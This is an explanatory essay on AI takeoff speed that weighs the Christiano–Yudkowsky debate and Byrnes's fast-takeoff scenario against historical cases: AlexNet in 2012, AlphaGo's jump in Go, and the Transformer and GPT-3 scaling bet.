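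He allowed for being wrong, giving a 30 percent chance to a fast takeoff and 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme course that Yudkowsky expects. The second figure is higher than his language suggested, since he had called some of Yudkowsky's models "bonkers" during the chats. A one-in-six chance of sudden and dangerous change would be worth preparing for, even if gradual change is much more likely.

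Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, questioned whether economic history could justify even that much confidence. Prices in a perfectly efficient market still can't reflect a fact of nature that nobody has discovered. Suppose someone in 1800 had learned that new physics would one day allow one bomb to destroy a city. They could not have used the history of steam engines and telescopes to predict how much further the damage might go.

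Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that a long record is useful evidence even if nobody knows what explains it. If one technology in 20 has had a sudden, large impact, he would start with a 5 percent chance for AI and then look for reasons to change it. New physics would be a good reason for the bomb. He saw no comparable difference between human brains and the neural networks people were already building.

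Bensinger thought Shah was starting from the wrong group of examples, because general intelligence has already taken over the world once, in humans. He compared judging AI by the record of all technologies to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. By this point they were disagreeing about whether human intelligence depends on something that current AI lacks and that developers could add all at once, which has little to do with the quality of institutions.

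### What counts as a field

Christiano's rule is that jumps happen where few people work. After the exchange, a commenter pointed out that whoever applies the rule can choose what counts as the field. Few people were building powered aircraft before the Wright brothers, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships are included. If a small group made a sudden breakthrough in AI, a defender of Christiano could say that few people had been working on the group's particular technique, even though many had been working on AI, so no result would count against the rule.

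Christiano responded in terms of tasks instead of techniques. He would be surprised if a neglected technique rapidly overtook the best existing way of doing something people care about a great deal, even something as broad as making money. He thinks start-ups that manage this account for a very small share of technological progress. Another commenter added that for every famous start-up there are many failures. If start-ups as a group earned investors 100 percent a year while everything else earned 5 percent, large companies would clearly be missing easy gains. If start-ups earned 10 percent, the difference could just be a reward for taking risks.

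Progress also looks smoother in a broader field. If one of a field's 100 equal parts improves tenfold overnight, the field as a whole improves by only 9 percent. The commenter who had raised the problem accepted this but replied that an average can hide the part that matters most. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, might look like a modest step in military technology as a whole.

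The same commenter suggested that the usual explanation may be backwards, and that researchers crowd into a field because it offers plenty of small, profitable improvements. Not many people can contribute where progress depends on a few large, difficult ideas. A crowd would then be a sign that progress is smooth now, but it wouldn't prevent a large idea from changing the field later.

The rule can be tested if the boundary is set before anyone looks at the result. One reasonable way to set it is to ask how much people were spending on the task that improved, and how much a better result would have been worth to them. By that standard, money spent on balloons counts only to the extent that its backers wanted what airplanes later provided.

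### Whether rare jumps matter most

Even if large jumps are uncommon, a few of them might cause most of the change. A commenter made this argument about the car, which ruined businesses that served horse owners, no matter how smoothly most other technologies were advancing.

Christiano guessed that about 10 percent of progress on computing problems that people care about comes from big jumps, and 90 percent from fairly smooth improvement. He was counting in multiples, so a program that becomes a million times faster has improved by six steps of ten times each, and jumps account for 0.6 of a step. The jumps would have made the program about four times faster, and smaller improvements would have supplied the remaining factor of about 250,000.

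This calculation already gives larger jumps more weight, which partly addresses the commenter's point. But it measures the size of an improvement, not its consequences. A fourfold gain might matter little in most years but a great deal if it took AI past a threshold like the one in a chain reaction. The 10 percent is also only a guess, and Christiano said he did not know the subject deeply.

Sorting methods show why a brilliant idea need not cause a visible jump. Insertion sort, a simple method, needs about 250 billion comparisons to sort a million randomly ordered items. Merge sort, a cleverer one, needs about 20 million, making it more than 10,000 times as efficient. But the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse wrote down the slow method in 1945, and the mathematician John von Neumann wrote down the fast one the same year, so computing as a whole never went decades without the improvement and then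 got it all at once. The commenter who had offered sorting as an example of a jump later conceded that performance changes more smoothly than ideas do, because putting an idea into practice takes work.

### How many searches there really are

A crowded field finds ideas quickly only if its members look in different places. Suppose 200 teams each have a 1 percent chance per year of finding a particular idea. If their searches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent. But teams with similar training may look in the same places. If they amount to only five independent searches, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 5 percent.

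| Independent searches | Found within 1 year | Found within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | Almost certain |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |
| 5 | 5% | 39% |

With five searches, there is an even chance that the idea will stay undiscovered for almost 14 years. An outsider who counted 200 busy teams would have no way of knowing this. These figures are invented, but they show how Yudkowsky could be right about a well-funded field.

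Another commenter pointed out that searching in different places creates its own problem. A researcher may have good reasons to believe in an unusual approach, based on years of specialized work that no investor can check. Investors hear many such claims and, like used-car buyers, discount them all. A successful small experiment can persuade them, but the researcher can't produce one if the approach achieves nothing until somebody spends a fortune on it.

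A late discovery need not cause a large jump. If an idea doubles the efficiency of AI training in a field where efficiency already doubles every year, finding it 14 years late still moves researchers forward by only one year. The first version may also work badly, in which case the gain arrives in stages. A huge jump requires a very powerful idea that works well almost immediately, and developers who already have what they need to exploit it. Delay can help only with the last requirement, by giving computers time to get cheaper.

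### Byrnes's undiscovered method

Steven Byrnes argues that such an idea exists. He has a doctorate in physics and has worked on AI safety since 2021, according to Doom Debates' *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) defends a scenario long associated with Yudkowsky, in which a small team with little computing power builds a system that soon goes from unimpressive to superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost every kind of thinking.

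Byrnes expects a method that learns more like the brain to reach that point, rather than large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as roughly one learning process repeated across 100 million similar units. The cortex's design has to fit in our genes, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain invented farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that there is a powerful and fairly simple way of learning that nobody has worked out yet.

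The obvious reply is that if so, someone would already have found it. Byrnes associates this kind of reply with Christiano and concedes a good deal to it. He agrees that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made many years earlier. But he lists some possible exceptions:

- the "torpedo" baseball bat, which became well known in 2025
- wheels on suitcases
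- the original Bitcoin
- nuclear chain reactions, which he includes only with hesitation

None of these is a close match for AI. The bat and the wheeled suitcase look like simple ideas that manufacturers overlooked, but the rewards were tiny compared with those for advanced AI. Bitcoin was worth almost nothing at first and became valuable over several years, in public. Byrnes points out that nuclear chain reactions had to wait until physicists understood the nucleus, and he suggests that AI may depend on a similar piece of missing knowledge. That is possible, but then the breakthrough would not be an unexploited gain, because nobody could have made it sooner.

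Byrnes found a better example in the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It carried a $1 million prize, and nobody had proved it when he was writing. He observed that the proof might be simple, since many proofs look elegant once found. The conjecture's long history supports his view that a large reward and many talented people do not guarantee an early discovery.

For the hidden method to cause a sudden change, it would also have to work well soon after its discovery. Byrnes guesses that it could learn to think at a human level on a single gaming graphics card, with about a thousandth of the computation used to train the leading language model of 2022. He also expects that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of work. A team of 30 could do that in a year, and he puts the upper limit at two years.

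He reasons that language models became useful early because they could copy human knowledge. A system that has to work everything out for itself would look useless for much longer. It would struggle to attract attention or money while existing models did everything better. By the time it could compete with them, it would already have solved most of the problems on the way to superintelligence. This challenges Christiano's belief that investors notice a new method before it takes the lead.

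François Chollet, an AI researcher, claims that OpenAI delayed human-level AI by five to ten years. He says its success drew the field away from other approaches and into language models, and led the top laboratories to stop publishing their research. If he is right, there are now fewer independent searches for breakthroughs, even though AI has gained thousands of researchers.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, answered Byrnes much as Christiano might have. He argued that somebody will have an inefficient version of the new method before anyone has an efficient one. Developers could combine the inefficient version with language models, so that its benefits arrive as part of the existing trend. He also expects someone with a large data center to train a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before a gaming card can train a superintelligence. If the method's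 efficiency improved fourfold every year, a company with 1,000 cards would be about five years ahead of a hobbyist with one card.

Byrnes doubted that combining the two methods would help. He argued that a woman who automatically repeated whatever she heard others say in the same situation would understand less. He compared language models to the Go programs that preceded the large improvements of 2016. Greenblatt replied that this comparison favored his side, because the earlier Go programs were already fairly strong and it took vast computing resources to beat the best humans. By analogy, language models would do a large share of human work before anything replaced them, which is very different from a surprise breakthrough in somebody's basement.

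Other readers disputed the estimate of computing power. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes of memory, about 3,000 times as much as a high-end gaming card has. The comparison is crude, since nobody knows how much of the brain a computer would have to copy.

By another reader's figures, it cost about $200,000 in 2025 to perform as many calculations as a human brain might in a lifetime, and the reader expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Earlier researchers could not afford many experiments on that scale, which may be why they missed the method. Their failure to find it is therefore weak evidence that it does not exist. But falling costs will also let far more people look for it, which makes it less likely that one small team will find it long before anyone else comes close.

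## Jumps in thinly funded fields: image recognition in 2012 and Go in 2016

In 2012 a neural network cut the error rate in the leading image recognition contest by almost half. Four years later, a program built around neural networks beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Christiano expects occasional jumps in fields where few people work and little money is at stake, so both results fit his view if the fields really were neglected. That would still leave unexplained why people neglected methods that worked so well.

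### What AlexNet combined

A neural network consists of simple units with adjustable connections between them. During training, a computer changes the connections slightly to reduce the network's mistakes on labeled examples. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Programs in the contest had to sort pictures from ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses.

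*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper) reports an error rate of 15.3 percent for AlexNet and 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The winning figure came from averaging the answers of seven networks, two of which had trained on extra pictures. A single network trained without the extra pictures had an error rate of 18.2 percent, which would still have won easily.

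The team also tested AlexNet on images from the 2010 contest, so its result can be compared with earlier ones. The best entry in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2 percent, and the best published result by 2011 was 25.7 percent. AlexNet reached 17.0 percent about a year later. That improvement would have taken about three and a half years if errors had kept falling by 2.5 points a year, or about four and a half if they had kept falling by 9 percent a year. Two earlier results are weak evidence of a trend, but the jump was probably worth a few years of progress.

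Most of the ingredients were older than that.

| Ingredient | What it does | Available since |
|---|---|---|
| Back-propagation | Works out how to change each connection to reduce errors | 1970s, popular from the mid-1980s |
| Convolutional network | Looks for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture | 1980, in its modern form by 1990 |
| Altered copies of training pictures | Give the network more examples | 2003 or earlier |
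| General programming of graphics chips | Speeds up training | 2007 |
| ImageNet | Supplies millions of labeled photographs | 2009 |
| Rectified linear units | Make large networks learn several times faster | 2010 |
| Dropout | Switches off random units so that the network memorizes less | 2012 |

Hinton and his colleagues wrote the paper that made back-propagation popular, though they did not invent the method, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains. The AlexNet team trained its network in five to six days on only two graphics cards made for video games. Hinton later joked that the team had paid for the cards while Krizhevsky's parents paid for the electricity, according to TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, a summary of a talk.

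The age of the network design makes the delay look worse than it was. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, estimated that ordinary processors had become more than 60,000 times faster since the early 1990s, and that graphics cards made training another 50 to 100 times faster. By those figures, training AlexNet on a 1991 personal computer would have taken at least 90,000 years.

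The labeled pictures did not exist in 1991 either. Earlier collections held tens of thousands of labeled images, while the ImageNet contest supplied 1.2 million for training. Krizhevsky and his co-authors call this dataset "the essential missing ingredient." ImageNet's creators took pictures from the web and paid people to label them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

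A well-informed team might have built something like AlexNet a year or two sooner, since ImageNet appeared in 2009 and researchers were using the same model of graphics card as AlexNet by January 2011. The delay in making the dataset may have been longer. Anyone who believed in large neural networks had a reason to pay for millions of labeled pictures as soon as the web could supply them, but few people with money believed in such networks.

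### Earlier networks on graphics chips

A graphics chip performs thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks. Researchers had trained small networks on such chips since 2005, but at first they had to rewrite every calculation as a drawing operation. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming language that made this unnecessary.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng trained networks up to 70 times faster on a graphics card than on an ordinary processor. They could train a network with 100 million adjustable connections in about a day instead of several weeks. The recent networks they listed for comparison had fewer than 4 million connections. Three years before AlexNet, they argued publicly that larger networks might perform much better.

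The next year, a group in Switzerland showed that an old method could set a record with enough computing power. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used plain back-propagation and one graphics card. Their best network misread 0.35 percent of handwritten digits, compared with 0.39 percent for the best earlier method, which was more complicated. Training took almost five days. An ordinary processor, at about a fortieth of the speed, would have needed more than six months.

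They wondered why nobody had published such an attempt before. They thought one reason was that networks with many layers had seemed to work no better than shallow ones. That belief was wrong, but a researcher would have had to run a computer for months to find out.

In January 2011 the Swiss group moved on to convolutional networks, which AlexNet would also use, and to the same model of graphics card as AlexNet. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the best published results on three picture benchmarks. Later that year the group won a contest to recognize traffic signs, with an error rate of 0.56 percent. People misidentified 1.19 percent of the same signs, and the best method without neural networks made about six times as many errors as the winner. These figures come from *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014),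 a history of the field by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was a member of the group.

By February 2012 the group had also trained a network on almost 940,000 images of Chinese characters, so it could already handle about as many examples as the ImageNet contest supplied. But these images were small and simple. One of the group's harder benchmarks had 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. AlexNet trained on 24 times as many photographs, each with 49 times as many pixels, for about 1,200 times as many pixels in total. A skeptic in 2011 could reasonably doubt that the method would work at that scale.

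Many people who did believe in neural networks were working on a different problem, because they hoped that networks could learn mainly from unlabeled images, which are much cheaper to collect. Raina and his co-authors had used their graphics card for this. Google had done the same on a far larger scale with ordinary processors. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes how Google trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabeled images, using 1,000 machines for three days.

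Google had a large neural network project before AlexNet won, with far more computing power than the three people in Toronto who built AlexNet. But the better idea at the time was to train on labeled pictures, as AlexNet did. This is a mild case of many researchers pursuing the same approach.

### Reviewers, funders and buyers

Most computer vision experts thought people had to design vision systems by hand, using detailed knowledge of the task. Around 2012, the field's leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks in the 1980s. The reviewers objected that a neural network learned everything from examples and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Researchers at another conference joked that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title reduced its chance of acceptance.

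The reviewers asked for an explanation of how vision works, while a company would have cared mainly about how many pictures the program got right. Researchers who needed publications had a good reason to avoid neural networks, whatever they thought of them. Other skeptics had a better argument. One told Hinton that he needed good results on the realistic pictures the field used, because the usual neural network benchmarks looked like toys. Hinton's team got those results, and the skeptics changed their minds.

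A few funders were more willing to take the risk. In 2004 the Canadian research organization CIFAR (2024) launched a program on neural networks that Hinton and several colleagues had proposed. It provided about $10 million over ten years, when hardly anyone else would pay for such research. A Swiss government agency helped fund the group that won the traffic-sign contest.

An average of $1 million a year is tiny compared with what the results were later worth. CIFAR apparently did a lot of good just by judging the chance of success better than other funders. This supports Christiano's belief that somebody usually picks up a promising idea, but the idea might have gone unfunded for much longer if a single organization had decided differently.

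Companies moved quickly after seeing the result. The Chinese technology company Baidu offered Hinton $12 million for his work. He and his two students instead formed a company and auctioned it from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe in December 2012, about two months after researchers discussed AlexNet's victory at a workshop. The journalist Cade Metz reports in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (2021) that Baidu, Google, Microsoft and a two-year-old London start-up named DeepMind bid by email.

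Google won and paid $44 million in March 2013 for a company with three employees and no product, according to BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*. The team had already published its method and released its code publicly, so Google was mostly paying for the three people. They received only a small part of the method's value to the world, but $44 million is still a large reward for work done with two graphics cards. It suggests that money was available to anyone who could produce convincing evidence.

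Google had started early, but the bidding war began only after AlexNet won. Christiano expects this order of events in a small field.

### How far ahead of the trend Go programs jumped

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, and each tries to surround more territory. To make a game even, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Players also use this handicap to describe differences in skill, so a person who needs three extra stones against an opponent is three stones weaker.

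Elo ratings, which come from chess, are based on who wins. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's chance of winning is

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating lead of 200 points gives a player a 76 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives 91 percent. DeepMind, which built the Go program AlphaGo, counted 230 points as one stone, so a player who is one stone stronger should win 79 percent of games without a handicap.

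AlphaGo used convolutional networks to suggest good moves and judge who was ahead, along with a search through possible continuations. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one, as Tag1's *What the AI insiders knew* recounts. Yudkowsky thought this victory should have surprised anyone with Christiano's view. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano answered by working out how far AlphaGo had departed from the earlier trend.

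1. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. By 2012 the best of them had reached the level of a strong amateur, about four or five dan on the amateur scale.
2. The first public version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui, was four or five stones stronger than the programs of four years earlier. About one of those stones came from using more computing power during games. The remaining three or four were close to what the old trend predicted.
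3. The Fan Hui version was already within one or two stones of the best humans. Christiano concluded that overtaking them was no great discontinuity.
4. It would be misleading to stop there, because AlphaGo was a prototype that was still improving fast. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, gained roughly another eight stones.
5. Programs were by then seven to ten stones ahead of the old trend, with about three stones due to extra computing power. Christiano called this about six years ahead of schedule, then lowered it to five because he thought DeepMind's ratings exaggerated the lead.

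Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in Go by handicap stones. He asked what the history of chess programs would look like measured in extra pawns. Rating points were the obvious measure, and he worried that someone had chosen stones in hindsight to make the jump seem predictable. Going from strong amateur to top professional in four years struck him as an enormous leap. He also suspected that the programs of 2012 had earned their amateur rank only under special conditions, such as timed games.

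Christiano replied that he had been using "stone" to mean a fixed number of rating points, not an actual handicap, and that the graph of the old trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. He repeated the calculation in points. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012, and programs had previously gained about 200 points a year. That was 16 years of progress in five years, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the old trend.

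He subtracted at least two years for better hardware. He also allowed for DeepMind's practice of rating its programs partly by their games against one another, which tends to exaggerate differences at the top. This left a lead of seven to nine years. His final best guess was ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5."

Yudkowsky was therefore wrong about the hindsight but right that the first estimate was too low. The second estimate also depends on its assumptions, though no change of units would reduce the lead to zero. If programs had been gaining a full stone, or 230 points, a year, 3,200 points would be 14 years of progress, and the lead before any deductions would be nine years instead of 11.

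Whether AlphaGo was a discontinuity depends partly on what is measured. A computer first beat the best human only slightly early, because programs were already getting close. But within two years of that win, programs reached a strength that was about a decade early.

### One programmer and a large laboratory

Christiano thinks Go programs improved suddenly because hardly anybody had been paying for better ones. Rémi Coulom, a French researcher, wrote one of the strongest, Crazy Stone, largely by himself. DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo listed 20 authors. Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014 for more than $500 million, although the laboratory had no product or revenue. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes the sale as giving DeepMind a parent company with plenty of cash.

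Suppose, as an invented example, that each stone of improvement takes ten person-years. Ten programmers would then produce one stone a year. If a laboratory added 50 more people, progress would rise to six stones a year, and after two years programs would be ten stones ahead of the old trend. Real research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, but a sudden increase in effort can produce a jump without any brilliant new idea.

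Yudkowsky used the same case to argue that small changes in technology can have large effects. He pointed out that AlphaGo contained little that was new for the AI of its day but still broke the trend in Go. His point is compatible with the investment explanation, since Christiano also thought AlphaGo had taken far more engineering than any earlier Go program.

But money alone could not have produced AlphaGo in 2005, because nobody yet knew how to train such large networks. Go programmers later benefited from years of image recognition research that they had not paid for. Any small field can jump ahead in this way, however efficiently its members work, when a much larger field develops a method that suits it.

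Programmers had worked much harder on chess than on Go, so if low investment explains the jump in Go, neural networks should have made less difference to chess. Yudkowsky guessed that the chess trend had jumped too, but he had no strong opinion and could not remember anyone remarking on it. Christiano found a list of the best chess programs by year, but its last entry was the first version to use a neural network, so he could not tell how much difference the method eventually made. A few more years of ratings would make chess a fair test of the low-investment explanation.

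Christiano conceded that if AI's ability to improve AI rose as quickly as the ability of Go programs had, the change would be extremely fast. He considered this unlikely because he expected heavy spending on AI research first. Spending in an important field can also rise quickly, and he mentioned that it might go from a few individuals to $10 billion from Google within a few years. Heavy investment makes progress smoother only after most of that increase has happened.

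### Whether the neglect was reasonable

Go is the easier case for Christiano to explain. A stronger Go program would have earned very little, so nobody had overlooked a valuable product, and programmers and investors had no good reason to spend millions of dollars on one. DeepMind did so mainly to develop and demonstrate methods it hoped to use elsewhere. The economic view predicts rapid progress when a rich company enters a thinly funded field.

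Image recognition is harder to explain this way. Hardly anyone funded large neural networks, but governments and companies paid many researchers to make computers recognize pictures. If the field is defined by that task, it was fairly active and neglected only one technique. In support of Yudkowsky's view, one could argue that people whose job was to find the best method dismissed neural networks for years, and that their journals and conferences rewarded them for doing so.

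Someone with Christiano's view can answer that the method was not the best for most of those years, because computers were too slow and datasets too small. When both improved, researchers set records on graphics cards within about three years and won the main contest within about five. Academic vision research was also small compared with what came later. On this reading, the field was a year or two late and corrected itself as soon as somebody produced clear evidence.

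The evidence favors Christiano on the length of the delay and Yudkowsky on its cause. The avoidable part of the delay was probably short, and the jump was only a few years of progress. But a few stubborn researchers produced the breakthrough cheaply, and most of the money came afterward.

Better records of spending would help decide between the two readings. If companies and governments worldwide had spent only a few million dollars a year on image recognition before 2012, the jump would be much like the one in Go. If they had spent hundreds of millions, almost entirely on methods designed by hand, the case for a serious shared mistake would be strong. It would also help to know what companies would have paid in 2010 for a program that made half as many errors. The auction is imperfect evidence of this, because by then the bidders knew that the method worked and were also competing for the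 people.

Low investment explains the jump in Go well if the gain required DeepMind's staff and computers. If one programmer with a few graphics cards could have made most of the gain in 2013, the obstacle was that nobody had tried, and Christiano would need to rely less on money to explain the jump.

### After the jumps

Computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within a year or two. By 2015 they had cut AlexNet's error rate by another factor of three, close to human performance on photographs. Errors fell by about 30 percent a year over that period, compared with about 9 percent a year before AlexNet. The larger effect of the 2012 result was to speed up later progress, so a forecast that extended the old trend would soon have been badly wrong.

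Facebook hired LeCun to run a new AI laboratory. Technology companies spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times more than in 2010, according to The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016). DeepMind later built programs that learned Go without studying human games, and then used the same approach for chess.

In 2021, Christiano thought AI had become a more ordinary industry. New ideas still appeared, but developers could increasingly get the same benefit by making a model somewhat larger, and he saw fewer big surprises each year.

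## The Transformer and the decision to build much larger language models, 2017 to 2020

Language models, which are networks that learn to write by predicting the next word of a text, did the most to make AI look like an ordinary industry. In 2017 a team based mainly at Google published the Transformer, a network design that made very large language models practical. But OpenAI, a much smaller laboratory, was the first organization to bet heavily on making them larger.

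### How the Transformer changed training

Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. The most successful kind, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), learns what to keep in the summary and what to discard.

Reading in order causes two problems. When an LSTM predicts the 1,001st word of a text, it can use the first word only if some trace of it has survived 1,000 updates to a fixed-size summary. The computer also has to finish each update before starting the next, which leaves much of a graphics chip's capacity unused.

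A Transformer connects words directly, using a method called attention. For each word, the network scores how relevant every earlier word is, then combines information from those words in proportion to their scores. In "The dog that chased the cats was tired," it can link "was" to "dog" without going through "cats." Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks since 2014, and the Transformer's eight inventors removed the recurrent part.

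During training the whole text is already available, so a Transformer can work on every position at once. An LSTM needs 1,000 consecutive updates to read 1,000 words, while a Transformer with 24 layers needs only 24 consecutive stages. But the Transformer has to compare about 500,000 pairs of words, and doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of pairs. Chips can do these comparisons at the same time, so developers could train much larger networks in a reasonable time.

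### OpenAI's bet on size

Anyone could use the published design, and OpenAI used it for a series of models called GPT, whose growth Gwern Branwen describes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, which are the adjustable connections in a network. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion, more than ten times as many as any network before it, but its design was about two years old. Given a few examples of a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, GPT-3 could often do the task without further training.

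OpenAI had some reason to expect larger models to work better. Earlier in 2020 its researchers had found that a language model's prediction error falls steadily as developers use more computation. Branwen states the relationship as

error = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the amount of computation in petaflop/s-days, a unit of about 86 quintillion arithmetic operations. Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the error by about 10 percent. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives an error of 1.73, and its results followed the predicted curve.

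The formula did not show what a model with that error would be able to do. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted when models would start learning new tasks from a few examples. Even Branwen, who came to believe strongly in larger models, had expected GPT-3 to be smaller and had suspected from other companies' results that the improvements would soon end.

GPT-3 was cheap for a large company. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an essay on how much larger companies could afford to make such models, puts the cost at $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, which equals GPT-3's estimated total of $15 million roughly every seven hours.

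### Why richer laboratories did not go first

Branwen thinks the richer laboratories lacked "the courage of their convictions." On this account, Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, preferred projects that could soon improve a product. DeepMind expected to build intelligence from separate algorithms for each of the brain's abilities, and would spend heavily only after finding the right algorithm. OpenAI could not win that kind of contest against a larger rival, so it had less to lose by betting that simple networks would become far more capable with size.

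DeepMind's spending supports part of this story. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, used about half as much computation as GPT-3. So DeepMind could already pay for a training run of nearly that size three years before GPT-3, and it chose to spend the money on Go.

People inside OpenAI also emphasized belief. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet before co-founding OpenAI, said of neural networks in general that the ideas already existed but people lacked the conviction to combine them with enough data and computing power. In 2019 he summarized his view as "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." Greg Brockman, another founder, recalled that the team behind OpenAI's video-game program kept expecting to hit a limit and never did. But people whose bet succeeded have a reason to credit their own conviction, and Branwen was judging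 the beliefs of Google Brain and DeepMind from outside.

Those companies were also less idle than the story suggests. Google had built the language models T5 and Meena, and Microsoft had built Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters. Turing-NLG was about 11 times as large as GPT-2 and about a tenth the size of GPT-3. If the other companies had kept making their largest model ten times larger each year, they would have reached GPT-3's size around 2021. On that rough estimate, OpenAI's boldness led to a model of that size about a year sooner.

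Five months after GPT-3 appeared, Branwen could find no new model even as large as Turing-NLG, leaving aside mixture-of-experts models such as Google's GShard, which use only part of the network for each word. But by 2022, Google, DeepMind and Facebook had all trained models on a similar scale to GPT-3. Branwen had expected them to be too set in their ways to respond in time.

If a company expected to keep $1 billion (an invented figure) from a successful large model, a $15 million attempt was worthwhile at any chance of success above 1.5 percent. A company that decided against the attempt either thought success very unlikely or expected to earn much less.

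Expecting GPT-3 to earn little would not have been foolish. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed it in 2021, Yudkowsky thought it had very few uses because it was not quite reliable or complete enough, and Christiano called it "still really dumb." A manager at Google could have foreseen its abilities perfectly and still doubted that it would make money. The larger missed opportunity was to learn early that language models would keep improving with size, and that knowledge was worth far more than GPT-3 itself.

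Yudkowsky asked how anyone would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the measurements would capture the change in quality many people felt. Christiano pointed out that OpenAI had spent about 100 times as much on GPT-3 as on GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues, discussed below, use an estimate that the computation behind notable models grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes more than three years, but OpenAI made it in little more than one. So GPT-3 was partly the result of a jump in spending, much like DeepMind's arrival in Go.

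### Which ideas made training cheaper

The Transformer's own contribution is harder to measure. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI and several co-authors, who had compared hundreds of past language models. Ho's team estimated the compute-equivalent gain from new methods between 2012 and 2023, meaning how many times more computation a developer using 2012 methods would have needed to match a model built with 2023 methods. The gain was 22,000.

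Gundlach's team trained a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They then replaced one component at a time with an older alternative and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same error.

| Newer component | What it does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Shapes each unit's output | 1.17 times |
| Rotary encoding | Tells the network where each word stands | 1.44 times |
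| Normalizing inputs before each layer instead of outputs after it | Keeps the numbers in the network in a stable range | 1.87 times |
| AdamW | Decides how far to adjust each connection | 1.67 times |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the size of the adjustments during training | Less than 1.05 times |

These gains do not multiply. When the researchers reverted four components at once to approximate an early Transformer, the separate results implied a 3.55-fold difference, but the actual difference was 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting the engine of a Ford Model T into a modern car. The mismatched car might perform even worse than the original Model T, which would make the modern engine look more important than it is. Going from an LSTM to the modern Transformer produced a 7.9-fold gain at this small size, well short of both 22,000 and the 21.7 that the separate results predicted.

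The team then trained LSTMs, early-style Transformers and modern Transformers at a range of sizes. As size increased, early and modern Transformers improved at nearly the same rate, so the later refinements helped about as much in a large run as in a small one. LSTMs improved more slowly, so the Transformer's advantage over them grew with size.

### How a gain can grow with scale

Every model has some error that no amount of training can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The researchers set this minimum at 1.9 and found that the rest of the error fell with the number of operations used in training, C:

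LSTM: error above the minimum = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Modern Transformer: error above the minimum = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Setting the two errors equal shows that a Transformer can match an LSTM trained with C operations while reducing computation by a factor of approximately C^0.28 / 4,200. The table applies this formula to a chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Operations in the LSTM run | Time for the LSTM | Time for an equally good Transformer | Saving |
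|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 100 seconds | 14 seconds | 7 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.8 hours | 6 minutes | 26 times |
| 10²⁰ | 12 days | 3 hours | 95 times |
| 10²² | 3 years | 3 days | 340 times |

The Transformer saves less than a minute and a half in the smallest run, but in the largest, the same design reduces an impractical project to a few days' work. The difference is even larger if the Transformer's performance is the target. To match a Transformer trained with 10²² operations, an LSTM would need several thousand times as much computation, because the LSTM gains so little from each increase in computation.

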